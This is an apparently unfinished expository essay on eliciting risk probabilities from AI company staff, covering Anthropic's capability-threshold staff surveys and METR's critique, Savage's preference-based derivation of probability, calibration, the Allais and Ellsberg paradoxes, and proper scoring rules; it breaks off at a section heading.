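# Eliciting Risk Probabilities from AI Company Staff: Savage's Preference Method, Scoring Rules and Bets

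## Why staff beliefs matter and what a good probability is

Probability elicitation means getting people to express their degree of belief as a number. Meteorologists have done it for decades, and nuclear engineers use it where failures are too rare to count. AI companies now use it for dangers they cannot test directly. Their employees know the newest models best, and what those employees believe has become part of the case that a model is safe enough to release. Statisticians and economists have several methods for eliciting such beliefs, including one from the American statistician L. J. Savage, who inferred probabilities from the choices people make. No known study compares these methods on AI company staff, so the evidence on which works best has to come from laboratory subjects, software developers, tournament forecasters and traders.

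Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it asked sixteen of its technical staff roughly whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Under the company's safety policy, a model that crosses a capability threshold triggers further obligations. One threshold was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the document of test results that accompanies the release, concludes mainly from the staff's answers that the model fell short of this threshold.

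Tests used to be enough to show that a model could not replace a researcher. In one, a model had to speed up a kernel, a piece of low-level code. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would represent about 40 hours of expert work, so a model that fell far short of it clearly lacked the capability. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the company's standard scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and memory) and 427-fold with an experimental one. It also passed most of the other thresholds, and Anthropic concluded that the tests "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling the capability out. Passing them doesn't show that a model has the capability either, because a researcher's job includes weeks of vaguely specified work that short tasks don't cover.

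Two months later, with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic stopped reporting the tasks scored between 0 and 1, because they "do not discriminate between recent model generations". Tasks with no maximum score still ranked the models. One involved speeding up the training of a language model, and a fourfold speedup represented four to eight hours of expert work. Opus 4.5 achieved about 17-fold, Opus 4.6 34-fold and Mythos Preview 52-fold. But all three were so far above the fourfold threshold that their ranking had little bearing on the question about the job.

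By September 2026 the company no longer ran these automated tests. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the most significant factor is the experience of people who had used the model in their daily work and did not find it close to replacing them. The threshold had also changed, and is now met if models could substitute for all the company's research scientists and engineers, at costs within a factor of five, or if AI is dramatically speeding up AI progress. Outside evaluators also rely on judgement. In November 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, was "uncertain" but thought it "unlikely" that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, which is a probability judgement without a number.

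Anthropic's stated reason for asking its staff was that measuring a model's effect on real research might be more accurate than using any fixed set of tasks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, by contrast describes the growing use of expert judgement as partly a way of making up for weak evaluations. It warns that relying too heavily on expert judgement moves the uncertainty into the experts' judgements without reducing it. Either view can be right about a particular survey, depending on how good its probabilities are, which we can sometimes check.

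### Three classes of question

Whether anyone can check depends first on when the answer arrives. A question resolves when an agreed event or date settles its answer.

Near questions resolve within months. Anthropic has an internal test called CoBench, in which a model gets a past snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages and must find the causes of faults that engineers solved. The company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. One near question is whether any Claude model will score 85% on CoBench by the end of June 2027. An employer could pay for accurate answers, and everyone would know by July who had been right.

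Questions about the distant future take decades to resolve. One example is whether AI systems will do all the research at the leading laboratories by 2050. The answer will come far too late to guide a release decision in 2026, and few employees will care much about a bonus paid in 2050 for an accurate forecast.

Unpayable questions either never resolve or resolve in a way that leaves nobody to pay. Whether an AI model would have caused a disaster if the company had released it without safeguards will never be resolved, because nobody will run that experiment. If AI causes human extinction this century, nobody will be left to collect on a bet that it would. Jackson and colleagues describe the general difficulty by contrast with flood insurance. An actuary can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes that risk models describe have not happened, and the models are meant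 to help avoid them.

The question about the entry-level researcher is not strictly a near question, despite its three-month horizon. It is about what the model could become after three months of work on scaffolding and tools, and if nobody does that work, nothing will settle the answer. To make it a near question, the company would have to commit to the work and name a judge and a test in advance.

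### Coherence

A degree of belief is how strongly a person expects something, on a scale from 0 to 1. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) sets out one way to define it using bets, which goes back to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. Your probability for an event is π if you would regard as fair a bet that returns c(A − π) to you, where A is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and c is a small stake that may be positive or negative. With π at 0.3 and c at $100, you gain $70 if the event happens and lose $30 if it does not. With c at −$100, the gains and losses swap. Since you must accept both versions as fair, if you quoted a number above or below your real belief, you would expect to lose money on one of them.

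Coherence means that a person's probabilities obey the laws of probability. Suppose an engineer thinks a model has a 30% chance of passing some test by June and an 80% chance of not passing, and someone sets the stake c at $100 for a bet on each outcome. If the model passes, she wins $70 on the first bet and loses $80 on the second. If it doesn't, she loses $30 on the first and wins $20 on the second. She loses $10 either way. Under Dawid's principle of coherence, a person may not treat as fair any set of bets that is certain to lose money. It follows that probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, and that the probability of one of several mutually exclusive events happening must equal the sum of their probabilities.

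Joyce (2009) states the requirement without money, as three conditions on a function b that gives the strength of each belief. A logical truth gets a higher value than a contradiction. Every other statement gets a value between those two, or equal to one of them. And for any statements X and Y,

b(X or Y) + b(X and Y) = b(X) + b(Y).

The engineer breaks the last condition. If X is "passes" and Y is "does not pass", the left side is 1 + 0 and the right side is 1.1.

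A person's probabilities can be coherent and still be wrong. Someone who gives 99% to an event happening and 1% to it not happening is coherent about that event, no matter what it is.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if the things she gives a probability of x% happen about x% of the time. If it rains on about three in ten of the days when she gave rain a 30% chance, we can treat her 30% as a 30% chance. Discrimination is a separate quality, which means giving higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that do not. The invented record below shows three forecasters' answers to the same ten yes-or-no questions, five of which came out yes.

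| Question | Happened? | Ruth | Sam | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | yes | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | yes | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| 4 | yes | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | no | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| 6 | yes | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 7 | no | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| 8 | no | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 9 | no | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | no | 10% | 50% | 20% |

All three are coherent, provided each assigns the remaining probability to "no". Ruth is badly calibrated, since only three of her five 90% events happened and two of her five 10% events did. She does discriminate a little, with an average of 58% on the events that happened and 42% on the others. Sam is perfectly calibrated, but his probabilities don't help anyone tell the ten cases apart. Dawid makes the same point with a weather forecaster who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every day. Ines is calibrated and discriminates better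 than Ruth, with averages of 68% and 32%.

Bad calibration can sometimes be corrected. Dawid mentions the common suggestion that if a forecaster's 30% events happen 20% of the time, the user should read her 30% as 20%. Ruth's numbers would still carry some information after this kind of correction, but Sam's contain none to recover. The correction requires a long record of forecasts, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see three or fewer of five 90% events happen about 8% of the time by chance.

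Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each result before making the next forecast is certain that he will prove calibrated in the long run, whatever his record so far. Suppose that every evening he names a temperature that he thinks tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. He has already taken the earlier results into account, so he regards each day as a new toss of a fair coin and is certain that in the long run half the maximums will be above his figures. If 80% of them are, his own probabilities still leave him no room to conclude that something is wrong with his method. Dawid took this as a problem for the theory of coherence, since no sensible person is that sure of himself. For a company that surveys its staff, it means that an employee's confidence in her own probabilities is poor evidence of their calibration, and someone else has to compare them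 with what happened.

### Why rare events are so hard to check

The probabilities that matter most in AI safety are small, and checking small probabilities against outcomes takes a great many cases. Suppose an employee is asked every quarter how likely it is that an AI system will contribute, in the next quarter, to an event with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Jackson and colleagues report that California's Senate Bill 53 uses roughly this threshold for catastrophic risk. If the employee says 1% each time and her critics think the true rate is 5%, it would take many quarters of outcomes to tell which figure is closer.

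If the critics are right that the rate is 5%, the probability that n independent questions all pass without an event is 0.95ⁿ. To reject that rate at the 5% significance level, this probability must be below 0.05. It is 0.051 for 58 questions and 0.0485 for 59, so the employee needs 59 independent questions in a row without an event, which takes almost fifteen years at one question a quarter. Even if her forecast of 1% is exactly right, the chance of such a run is only about 55%, so she may well fail the test. Ruling out a true rate of 2% in the same way takes 149 questions.

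Assuming that the questions are independent is also optimistic. Successive models from one company share much of their training and safeguards, so what goes wrong with one may well go wrong with the next. Jackson and colleagues note a related problem in risk modelling, where most modellers treat a language model's abilities at different steps of an attack as unrelated, although they tend to rise together. Fifty-nine questions about closely related systems may provide no more evidence than a handful of independent ones. In practice, a company can check its staff's calibration on events of moderate probability and hope that it carries over to rare ones.

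### Ways of asking, and two ways to get a bad answer

A plain question asks for a probability, with no payment tied to the answer. Preference-based elicitation infers the probability from a person's choices, such as between $100 if the model passes and a lottery ticket with a known 30% chance of $100. A proper scoring rule pays by a formula designed so that a person who wants the highest expected payment should report their true belief. In a bet, the person stakes money on the event at stated odds.

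In theory, these methods are closely related. *Accuracy and Calibration*, from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, explains strictly proper scoring in terms of accuracy alone. Someone whose probability is 70% expects any other number to be less accurate. De Finetti had argued for coherence from both gambling and a quadratic scoring rule, and the two arguments lead to the same concept of coherence. *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, gives conditions under which other strictly proper rules can replace the quadratic rule. The methods differ in practice, when people with jobs and opinions of their own have to answer.

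Two things can then go wrong. A person can misreport her belief, saying 5% when she thinks 20%, or she can accurately report a belief that is mistaken, saying 5% when she thinks 5% but is wrong to think it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) raises both worries about the Opus 4.6 survey. The title and opening told staff that their answers would help to rule a safety level in or out, the key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", and people whose answers implied more risk got follow-up messages. Any of these could nudge someone towards giving a lower number than she believes, although METR had no reason to think that the messages put strong pressure on anyone. METR also doubted, based on its randomized trials with software developers, that staff are calibrated about AI's effects on their own work. It rated the wording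 and the follow-ups as minor issues and calibration as a significant one.

The answer options were also too coarse. The lowest was "below 50%", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 45%. A finer scale fixes this with no downside.

Paying an employee for accuracy mainly reduces misreporting, because it gives her a reason to write down 20% if she believes 20%. It may also get her to think a little longer or look something up, which could improve her belief, but it cannot give her knowledge she has no way of getting. If Ruth sincerely believed her 90% and 10%, she would have reported the same numbers under a perfect payment formula.

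## Savage's argument that preferences reveal probabilities

People's choices depend on both what they believe and what they want. An engineer who turns down a bet that a model will fail may think failure unlikely, or she may dislike gambling. Anyone who infers beliefs from choices has to separate the effects of belief and desire, as Richard Bradley notes in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*. Savage (1972) gave the most complete answer in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954. He built on earlier attempts by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and by de Finetti to infer beliefs from bets.

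### Betting quotients

De Finetti's fair bet has to be acceptable from both sides. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, compare this to sharing a cake, where one child cuts and the other chooses. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 3% chance of a serious AI incident this quarter. She names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if the incident happens, and a colleague then decides whether she has to buy or sell the ticket at that price. If she names $1, he may make her sell a ticket she thinks is worth $3. If she names $5, he may make her buy it. At $3, she expects no loss either way. Her betting quotient is her price divided by the prize. If she believes the probability is p but names a quotient of q, she risks an expected loss of |p − q| for every dollar of the prize.

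The game works only under strong assumptions. She must have an exact price in mind, not care which side she ends up on, and have no idea what her colleague thinks. If she knew what he thought, she could base her price on his belief instead of her own. For example, if he believes the chance is 10%, she can name $9, expect him to buy, and collect $9 for a ticket she values at $3.

The price a person puts on a bet can also misstate her belief if she doesn't value money in proportion to the amount. Suppose she values sums of money by their square roots, so that $100 is worth ten times as much to her as $1, and believes that an event has a 30% chance. A ticket paying $100 if it happens is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 to her, the same as $9 in cash. Someone who inferred her belief from that price would conclude that it was 9%. The example is extreme for sums this small, but this problem is why Savage found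 de Finetti's method unsatisfactory. The method works only if the stakes are tiny or the value of money is proportional to the amount.

In a 1926 essay quoted in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, Ramsey wanted "a purely psychological method of measuring belief". He began with an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose she prefers a week at the beach to a week in the mountains, but doesn't mind whether she gets the beach on heads and the mountains on tails or the other way round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* defines her probability for heads in this case as one half.

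An even chance can be used to measure how much she values things. An outcome lies halfway in value between two others if she finds it exactly as good as an even chance of each. Once she has a scale of values U, other probabilities follow. If she finds b for certain exactly as good as getting a if an event happens and c if it doesn't, her probability for the event is

(U(b) − U(c)) / (U(a) − U(c)).

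For the person with the square-root values, a is $100, b is $9 and c is $0, so the formula gives (3 − 0)/(10 − 0), which is the correct 30%. But using the formula requires measuring her values first, and any error in that measurement carries over to the probability.

### States, consequences and acts

Savage found a way to work out a person's probabilities before working out her values. He considered asking people which of two events they think more probable, but rejected this as a foundation because their answers might have no connection with how they act. If a belief does affect someone's actions, we should be able to test it through those actions.

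Savage's example is a man about to open two eggs, one brown and one white. We offer him a dollar if he picks an egg that turns out to be good, and promise to swap both eggs for good ones whatever happens. If he picks the brown egg, he thinks it is more likely to be good than the white one. The size of the prize doesn't matter, because it is the same for both eggs. The swap removes any other interest he has in the eggs. An AI company can't remove an employee's interest in their shares or safety in the same way.

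Savage was also willing to ask people what they would do if someone made them an offer. He thought this was ideal for people checking whether their own decisions are consistent. He saw it as a compromise for measuring other people's beliefs, since it is cheaper than making real offers but less rigorous.

His theory describes a decision in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state is a description of the world that settles everything relevant to the decision. A consequence is what the person ends up with. An act assigns a consequence to every state, and the only evidence the theory uses is which acts the person prefers. Suppose the researcher can bet on the AI incident or on a draw from a bag of 100 numbered balls. There are 200 states, because each ball may be drawn with or without an incident. The incident ticket is an act that gives her $100 in the 100 states with an incident and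 nothing in the others. A ticket on balls 1 and 2 gives her $100 in four states, two with an incident and two without.

### The postulates

Savage laid down seven postulates about these preferences. The most basic is that she can compare any two acts and that, if she prefers a to b and b to c, she does not prefer c to a. Savage wrote that such a cycle in his own preferences made him as uncomfortable as a logical contradiction, and that when he looked at the three preferences together, at least one turned out not to be a preference.

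Savage introduced the sure-thing principle with a businessman considering buying a property shortly before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys without waiting for the result. Pawitan and Lee point out that the formal postulate compares four acts, not two, and explain it with a horse race.

| Ticket | Horse A wins | Horse B wins | Horse C wins |
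|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| A or C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| B or C | $0 | $100 | $100 |

If you prefer the ticket on A to the ticket on B, you must also prefer "A or C" to "B or C". The two tickets in each pair pay the same if horse C wins, so that possibility should not affect your choice between them.

State-independence means that her ranking of consequences stays the same whatever she learns about the state. Savage considers a person choosing between buying a swimsuit and buying a tennis racket before a picnic. The person prefers the swimsuit, but would prefer the racket if they learned that the picnic was nowhere near water. Savage answers that the consequences are really experiences, such as a swim with friends or sitting on a beach holding a racket, rather than owning a swimsuit, and that the person ranks these experiences the same way wherever the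 picnic is. For the incident ticket, the postulate means that she prefers $100 to nothing whether or not there is an incident. To infer a probability from her choices, we also have to assume that the $100 adds the same value for her in both cases, which may be false if her job depends on the outcome.

The postulate makes an exception for null events, in which the person doesn't care which consequence she gets. Pawitan and Lee give the example of someone who doesn't care what happens to his wealth after he dies, so every fatal event is null for him. Savage's method assigns null events a probability of zero, so if the prizes are worthless after human extinction, the researcher's choices will imply that extinction is impossible, even if she thinks it has a 20% chance.

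The postulate that defines "more probable" is about bets that offer the same prize. If an employee would rather win $100 if A happens than $100 if B happens, she should also prefer to bet on A when the prize is $200 or anything else she wants. Savage admitted that somebody might change his mind when the prize went up from a penny to a dollar, because a penny was not worth the trouble of thinking. He dealt with this by pretending that thinking takes no effort. Since it does take effort, the prize should be large enough to make a busy employee consider the question.

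Another postulate requires that, if she prefers one act to another, the states can be divided into events so small that changing the consequence on any one of them would not change her preference. Savage justifies this with the example of a coin. Suppose she thinks C more probable than B. If she tosses a coin enough times, even an unfair one, any particular sequence of heads and tails is so improbable that adding it to B still leaves C more probable.

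The fine-partition postulate rules out infinitely bad consequences. If the researcher regards human extinction as infinitely bad, adding any chance of it to an act, however small, makes that act worse than every act without it, so no event is small enough to leave her preferences unchanged. A reader commenting on *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* objects that the postulate is partly an assumption about what the world contains, while rules such as not having circular preferences are standards for how to act. In the reader's view, it makes little sense to call someone irrational because the world has no suitable coin. This objection matters less in elicitation, because whoever asks the questions can bring the coin or the bag of balls.

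The two remaining postulates are technical. One is that she prefers at least one consequence to another, since otherwise there would be nothing to bet with. The other extends the theory to acts with infinitely many possible consequences. It requires that if she finds every possible consequence of one act at least as good as a second act, she does not prefer the second act to the first.

### From choices to numbers

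The derivation starts by ordering events. A is more probable than B for a person if she would rather win a prize if A happens than win the same prize if B happens. The postulate about prizes ensures that this order doesn't depend on the prize. The sure-thing principle ensures that the order behaves like an order of probabilities, because adding the same event to both A and B, when it overlaps with neither, never changes which is more probable, as with horse C.

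We can put a number on an event's probability by comparing the event with coin tosses. Suppose she tosses a coin ten times and thinks each of the 1,024 possible sequences equally probable. If she would rather bet on the AI incident than on any 30 of the sequences, but would rather bet on 31 sequences than on the incident, then her probability for the incident is between 30/1,024 and 31/1,024, or about 2.93% to 3.03%. More tosses narrow this range. In general, let k(A, n) be the largest number of pieces, out of n, that together are no more probable than A. Savage proved that k(A, n)/n approaches a limit as n grows, and this limit is P(A).

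He didn't need the pieces to be exactly equal. It is enough that any r pieces together are never more probable than any r + 1, and then

(k(A, n) − 1)/n ≤ P(A) ≤ (k(A, n) + 2)/n.

The two ends are only 3/n apart, so they converge on a single number as n grows. These limits also add up as probabilities should. If A and B can't both happen, the number of pieces that fit into A plus the number that fit into B is within two of the number that fit into "A or B", and that error becomes negligible when divided by a large n.

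With the probabilities in hand, Savage could measure values. Set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of $100 at 1. If she finds $40 for certain exactly as good as a 50-in-100 draw for $100, the utility of $40 is 0.5. The sure-thing principle lets us replace every $40 in a complicated act with this draw, and so on for every other consequence, until the act is a single chance of winning $100. She prefers whichever act gives her the better chance. This is the same as preferring the act with the higher expected utility,

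P(E₁)U(x₁) + P(E₂)U(x₂) + … ,

where she gets consequence x₁ if E₁ happens, x₂ if E₂ happens, and so on.

Savage proved in his representation theorem that if her preferences satisfy the postulates, there is exactly one probability measure, and a utility scale unique apart from its zero and unit, for which she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. She doesn't have to know these probabilities or utilities, since they describe how she chooses. According to *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability*, Peter Fishburn later showed that the postulates also put upper and lower limits on utility.

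### Matching an AI incident to an urn

Suppose now that we don't know the researcher's probability. She would rather have $100 if an AI incident occurs this quarter than $100 if one of 2 marked balls comes out of a bag of 100. But she would rather have the draw if there are 4 marked balls. Write p for her probability of an incident. The first choice means that

pU($100) + (1 − p)U($0) > 0.02U($100) + 0.98U($0),

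which simplifies to (p − 0.02)(U($100) − U($0)) > 0. Since she prefers $100 to nothing, p must be above 2%. The choice with 4 marked balls shows in the same way that p is below 4%. How much she values $100 makes no difference, so this works just as well for the person with the square-root values, who would find her 30% ticket exactly as good as 30 marked balls.

Next we offer her a draw with 3 marked balls. If she prefers the draw, p is between 2% and 3%. If she prefers the other ticket, p is between 3% and 4%, and if she finds the two exactly equal, p is 3%. Each further choice halves the range, so after five more it is about 0.03 percentage points wide, though the bag will need more balls to offer fractions of a percent. Her matching probability is the chance at which she no longer cares which ticket she gets.

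Real payments complicate this, because once people get what they most want, their other choices become hypothetical. Savage imagines a hot man who prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a beer. After his swim, he can't tell us much about how he would have chosen between the shower and the beer. The statistician W. Allen Wallis suggested asking him to rank all three, then drawing two at random and giving him the one he ranked higher. Similarly, we can give the researcher a fixed list of draws, from 1 marked ball upwards, and ask her to choose between each draw and the incident ticket. She knows that we will pick one of these choices at random and give her the ticket she chose.

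### What coherence implies about calibration

The theorem shows only that consistent preferences fit a probability. That probability can still be wrong, so incidents may not happen in about 3% of the quarters to which she gives a 3% chance. In his comment on Dawid's paper, Joseph Kadane describes a forecaster who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. The forecaster's beliefs are coherent, but Kadane expects them to be proved wrong within days.

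Two coherent people can also disagree widely. Suppose one researcher's betting quotient for an incident is 3% and another's is 30%. An outsider can buy a ticket that pays $100 if the incident happens from the first researcher for $3, sell it to the second for $30, and keep $27 whatever happens. Pawitan and Lee describe a trade like this, which they credit to J. M. Ryder. Neither researcher's own bets are certain to lose, so checking each one's choices for consistency would not show which of them is closer to the truth.

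Dawid proved that coherent forecasters must be certain they will be calibrated in the long run. This also applies to any subset of their forecasts, as long as someone decides whether to include each one before seeing its result. Real forecasters can be calibrated overall but not on a subset. Suppose that wet days follow wet days 70% of the time and dry days follow dry days 70% of the time, so that half of all days are wet. Someone who forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day will be calibrated overall, but it will rain on 70% of the days that follow a wet day. Similarly, an employee's forecasts could be calibrated overall but far off in the weeks after a new model's release.

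A forecaster with a bad record might want to correct her own forecasts, saying 20% whenever she is inclined to say 30%. Dawid showed that she can't do this coherently, because her 30% is supposed to take her record into account already. A company can correct her forecasts from outside without this problem. Dawid concluded that she should still treat her probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical system, and change them if they keep failing, although the new ones may not be better. Kadane objected that a fully coherent forecaster would have to say in advance how she would respond to every possible future discovery, which nobody can do. He also saw no point at which a finite run of bad results would refute a claim about the infinitely long run.

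In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued that long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent forecaster's opinions to another's, since every coherent forecaster is almost sure that she will be well calibrated in the long run. He also warned that rewarding calibration over a short run encourages people to misreport. Suppose a forecaster has said 30% on nine days, and it rained on two of them. On the tenth day she thinks rain is 95% likely. If she says 30% again, she thinks she has a 95% chance of ending with three wet days out of ten, which would make her perfectly calibrated. Proper scoring rules, which Savage wrote about in a 1971 paper, remove this incentive.

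If an incident happens in a quarter when the researcher honestly put the chance of one at 3%, she may have been unlucky or she may have known too little. Frank Lad writes in *The calibration question* that a subjectivist has to weigh these explanations against each other. The researcher can't learn much from one quarter about which is right.

### Allais and the value of certainty

People often break the postulates. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example against the sure-thing principle. In it, you get one of 100 lottery tickets at random and choose between Gambles 1 and 2, and then, separately, between Gambles 3 and 4.

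| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because Gamble 1 makes them rich for certain, and also prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because Gamble 4 has a much larger prize and almost the same chance of winning. No utility scale fits both choices. With U($0) set at 0, the first preference means that 0.11U($500,000) is greater than 0.1U($2,500,000), and the second means that it is smaller. Pawitan and Lee report that when Allais presented the problem at a meeting in 1952, the people who chose this way included Paul Samuelson, Milton Friedman and Kenneth Arrow, who all later won the Nobel prize in economics.

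Savage made the same choices at first. Then he laid the gambles out by ticket, as in the table, and noticed that tickets 12 to 100 pay the same within each pair. Only tickets 1 to 11 matter, and for those tickets the two decisions are identical. He decided he would rather have the $500,000 than a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and felt he had "corrected an error". He regarded the postulates as standards for checking one's own decisions, and accepted that people often break them.

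Pawitan and Lee object that Savage could just as well have switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because the principle only requires the two choices to match. They do offer an argument for the principle. If one ticket settles both decisions, Gambles 1 and 4 together pay exactly as much as Gambles 2 and 3 together, whichever ticket you get, so it makes no sense to prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and also Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. They suspect that people think of the two decisions as separate lotteries.

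Savage's answer is good advice for someone who wants to improve her own decisions, but a company inferring probabilities from its employees' choices needs the postulates to hold for the choices they actually make. The Allais problem has only a limited effect on that inference. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed partly to explain the problem, replaces each probability p with a decision weight π(p). The common choices fit the theory if π(0.89) + π(0.11) is less than 1. If the researcher thinks an incident has a 3% chance and treats it like any other 3% chance, she gives the incident ticket and the 3-ball draw the same weight, whatever that weight is. She therefore still finds them equally good, and her matching probability is correct even though she doesn't maximize expected utility.

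### Ellsberg and unknown odds

Daniel Ellsberg's example from 1961 is more damaging. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions, and one ball is drawn at random. Most people would rather win $100 if the ball is red than if it is black. But most would also rather win $100 if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. If the first choice showed that they think red more probable than black, the second would show the opposite. They seem to prefer bets with known odds, since exactly 30 balls are red and exactly 60 are black or yellow.

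Ellsberg tried the problem on well-known economists and statisticians. Gérard Debreu, Robert Schlaifer and Samuelson kept to the sure-thing principle, while Jacob Marschak and Norman Dalkey cheerfully broke it. According to Ellsberg, Savage himself was among those dismayed to find that they wanted to break it.

Pawitan and Lee show how disliking unknown odds can make a person lose money. Suppose someone with this aversion would sell the ticket on black for $30 and the ticket on "red or yellow" for $65. One of the two is sure to win, so whoever buys both for $95 is certain of a $5 profit. Pawitan and Lee expect that intelligent people would stop being averse if they had to bet on both at once with a single ball deciding, though they argue for this rather than test it. They don't find it obvious that the aversion breaks the principle when the bets are separate and on separate draws.

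Matching an AI incident to a bag of balls compares unknown odds with known ones, so an aversion to unknown odds biases the answer. Suppose the researcher's best estimate is 3%, but she dislikes unknown odds enough to find the incident ticket only as good as 2 marked balls in 100. We would infer 2%. If the ticket instead pays $100 when there is no incident, she may find it only as good as 95 marked balls, and we would infer a 5% chance of an incident, even though her belief hasn't changed. A company would therefore underestimate how much risk such staff see if it only offered prizes for incidents, and overestimate it if it only offered prizes for no incident. People who like unknown odds would cause the opposite errors.

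It is therefore worth asking both ways. Her two matching probabilities, 2% and 95%, add up to 97% instead of 100%, which shows that something besides belief is affecting her choices. The 3-point gap doesn't show how to divide the correction between the two. Splitting it equally would give 3.5%, not the 3% she believes. An error of a point or so hardly matters for an event near 50%, but it could be a third of the estimate for a rare AI incident. The aversion is probably also strongest for novel risks, because there is no record of past cases to make the odds feel known.

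### When there is no preference to read

The postulates also require the researcher to prefer one ticket or be exactly indifferent in every pair, but she may do neither. Savage knew that he could determine his own probability that the next president would be a Democrat only roughly, although in theory he could do so to any number of decimal places. He considered allowing some acts to be incomparable, but guessed that this would be "a blind alley" that would make the theory much less powerful without making it much more realistic.

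Savage was also unhappy with treating uncertainty about a probability as a further probability. Suppose the researcher is torn equally between a 1% and a 5% chance of an incident. Averaging gives 3%, so according to the theory she should choose exactly as if she were sure of 3%, and the single figure no longer reflects her hesitation. In the 1972 edition he called it tempting to represent an unsure person by a set of probability measures instead of a single one.

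A small bonus can help to tell indifference from indecision. Suppose she can't choose between the incident ticket and a draw with 3 marked balls. If she is exactly indifferent, an extra dollar for taking either one should make her take it. If she still can't choose, whichever option carries the bonus, she has no settled preference. She may be sure that the incident ticket is better than 1 marked ball and worse than 6, but have no opinion about anything in between. The accurate record of her belief is then "1% to 6%". If she has to choose in every row of the questionnaire, her answers will give a more precise figure, but it may be different next week.

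How far to trust such a figure depends on whether the comparison with a game of chance makes sense to her. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) regards an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy between a real decision and a gambler's decision in a pure game of chance, and the analogy may not be convincing. Forecasting next quarter's score on an internal test, with years of earlier scores to look at, is quite like predicting a draw from a bag. Forecasting an unprecedented disaster is much less like that, and a researcher who has to match its probability to a proportion of marked balls may be making up an opinion on the spot.

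De Finetti thought the laws of probability were most useful in this situation, because they let people use probabilities they can judge directly to work out one they can't. The researcher may have no idea how likely an incident is, but be fairly sure that an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past the model's safeguards this quarter, and that an attacker who did would have a 30% chance of causing an incident. If that is the only way an incident could happen, these judgments commit her to a 3% probability of an incident. If she would still rather bet on 1 marked ball than on the incident, her opinions conflict, and she should revise whichever one she is least sure of.

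## How scoring rules and bets reward honest reports

Instead of offering the researcher tickets, a company could ask her for a number and pay her more the closer it turns out to be. Whether she then tells the truth depends on the formula. Suppose the company pays her $1,000 times the probability she gave to whatever happened, and she thinks an AI incident has a 3% chance this quarter. If she says 3%, she gets $30 if there is an incident and $970 if there isn't, which is worth $941.80 on average. If she says 0%, she gets nothing or $1,000, which is worth $970 on average. Saying 0% earns the most on average for her and for anyone else who thinks an incident is less likely than not.

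This formula is therefore not a proper scoring rule. A proper rule is strictly proper if reporting anything other than one's actual belief gives a worse expected score.

### The quadratic and logarithmic rules

The meteorologist Glenn Brier published the quadratic rule in 1950. In one version, a person who reports q gets 1 − (1 − q)² of the stake if the event happens and 1 − q² of it if the event doesn't happen. The squared error she loses is her Brier score, so lower Brier scores are better. If she believes p and reports q, her expected payment is

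p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p + 2pq − q².

An honest report of p gives 1 − p + p². Subtracting the first amount from the second leaves

p² − 2pq + q² = (p − q)².

This is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. A report that is 10 points too high loses as much on average as one that is 10 points too low, and the loss is the same wherever the belief lies on the scale.

Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. The expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p, so honesty is again best. The cost of misreporting is

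p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which statisticians call the relative entropy between the belief and the report. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, gives the range of these scores as everything from zero down to minus infinity. In practice, an employer would add a constant to make most payments positive.

### Scoring rules as menus of bets

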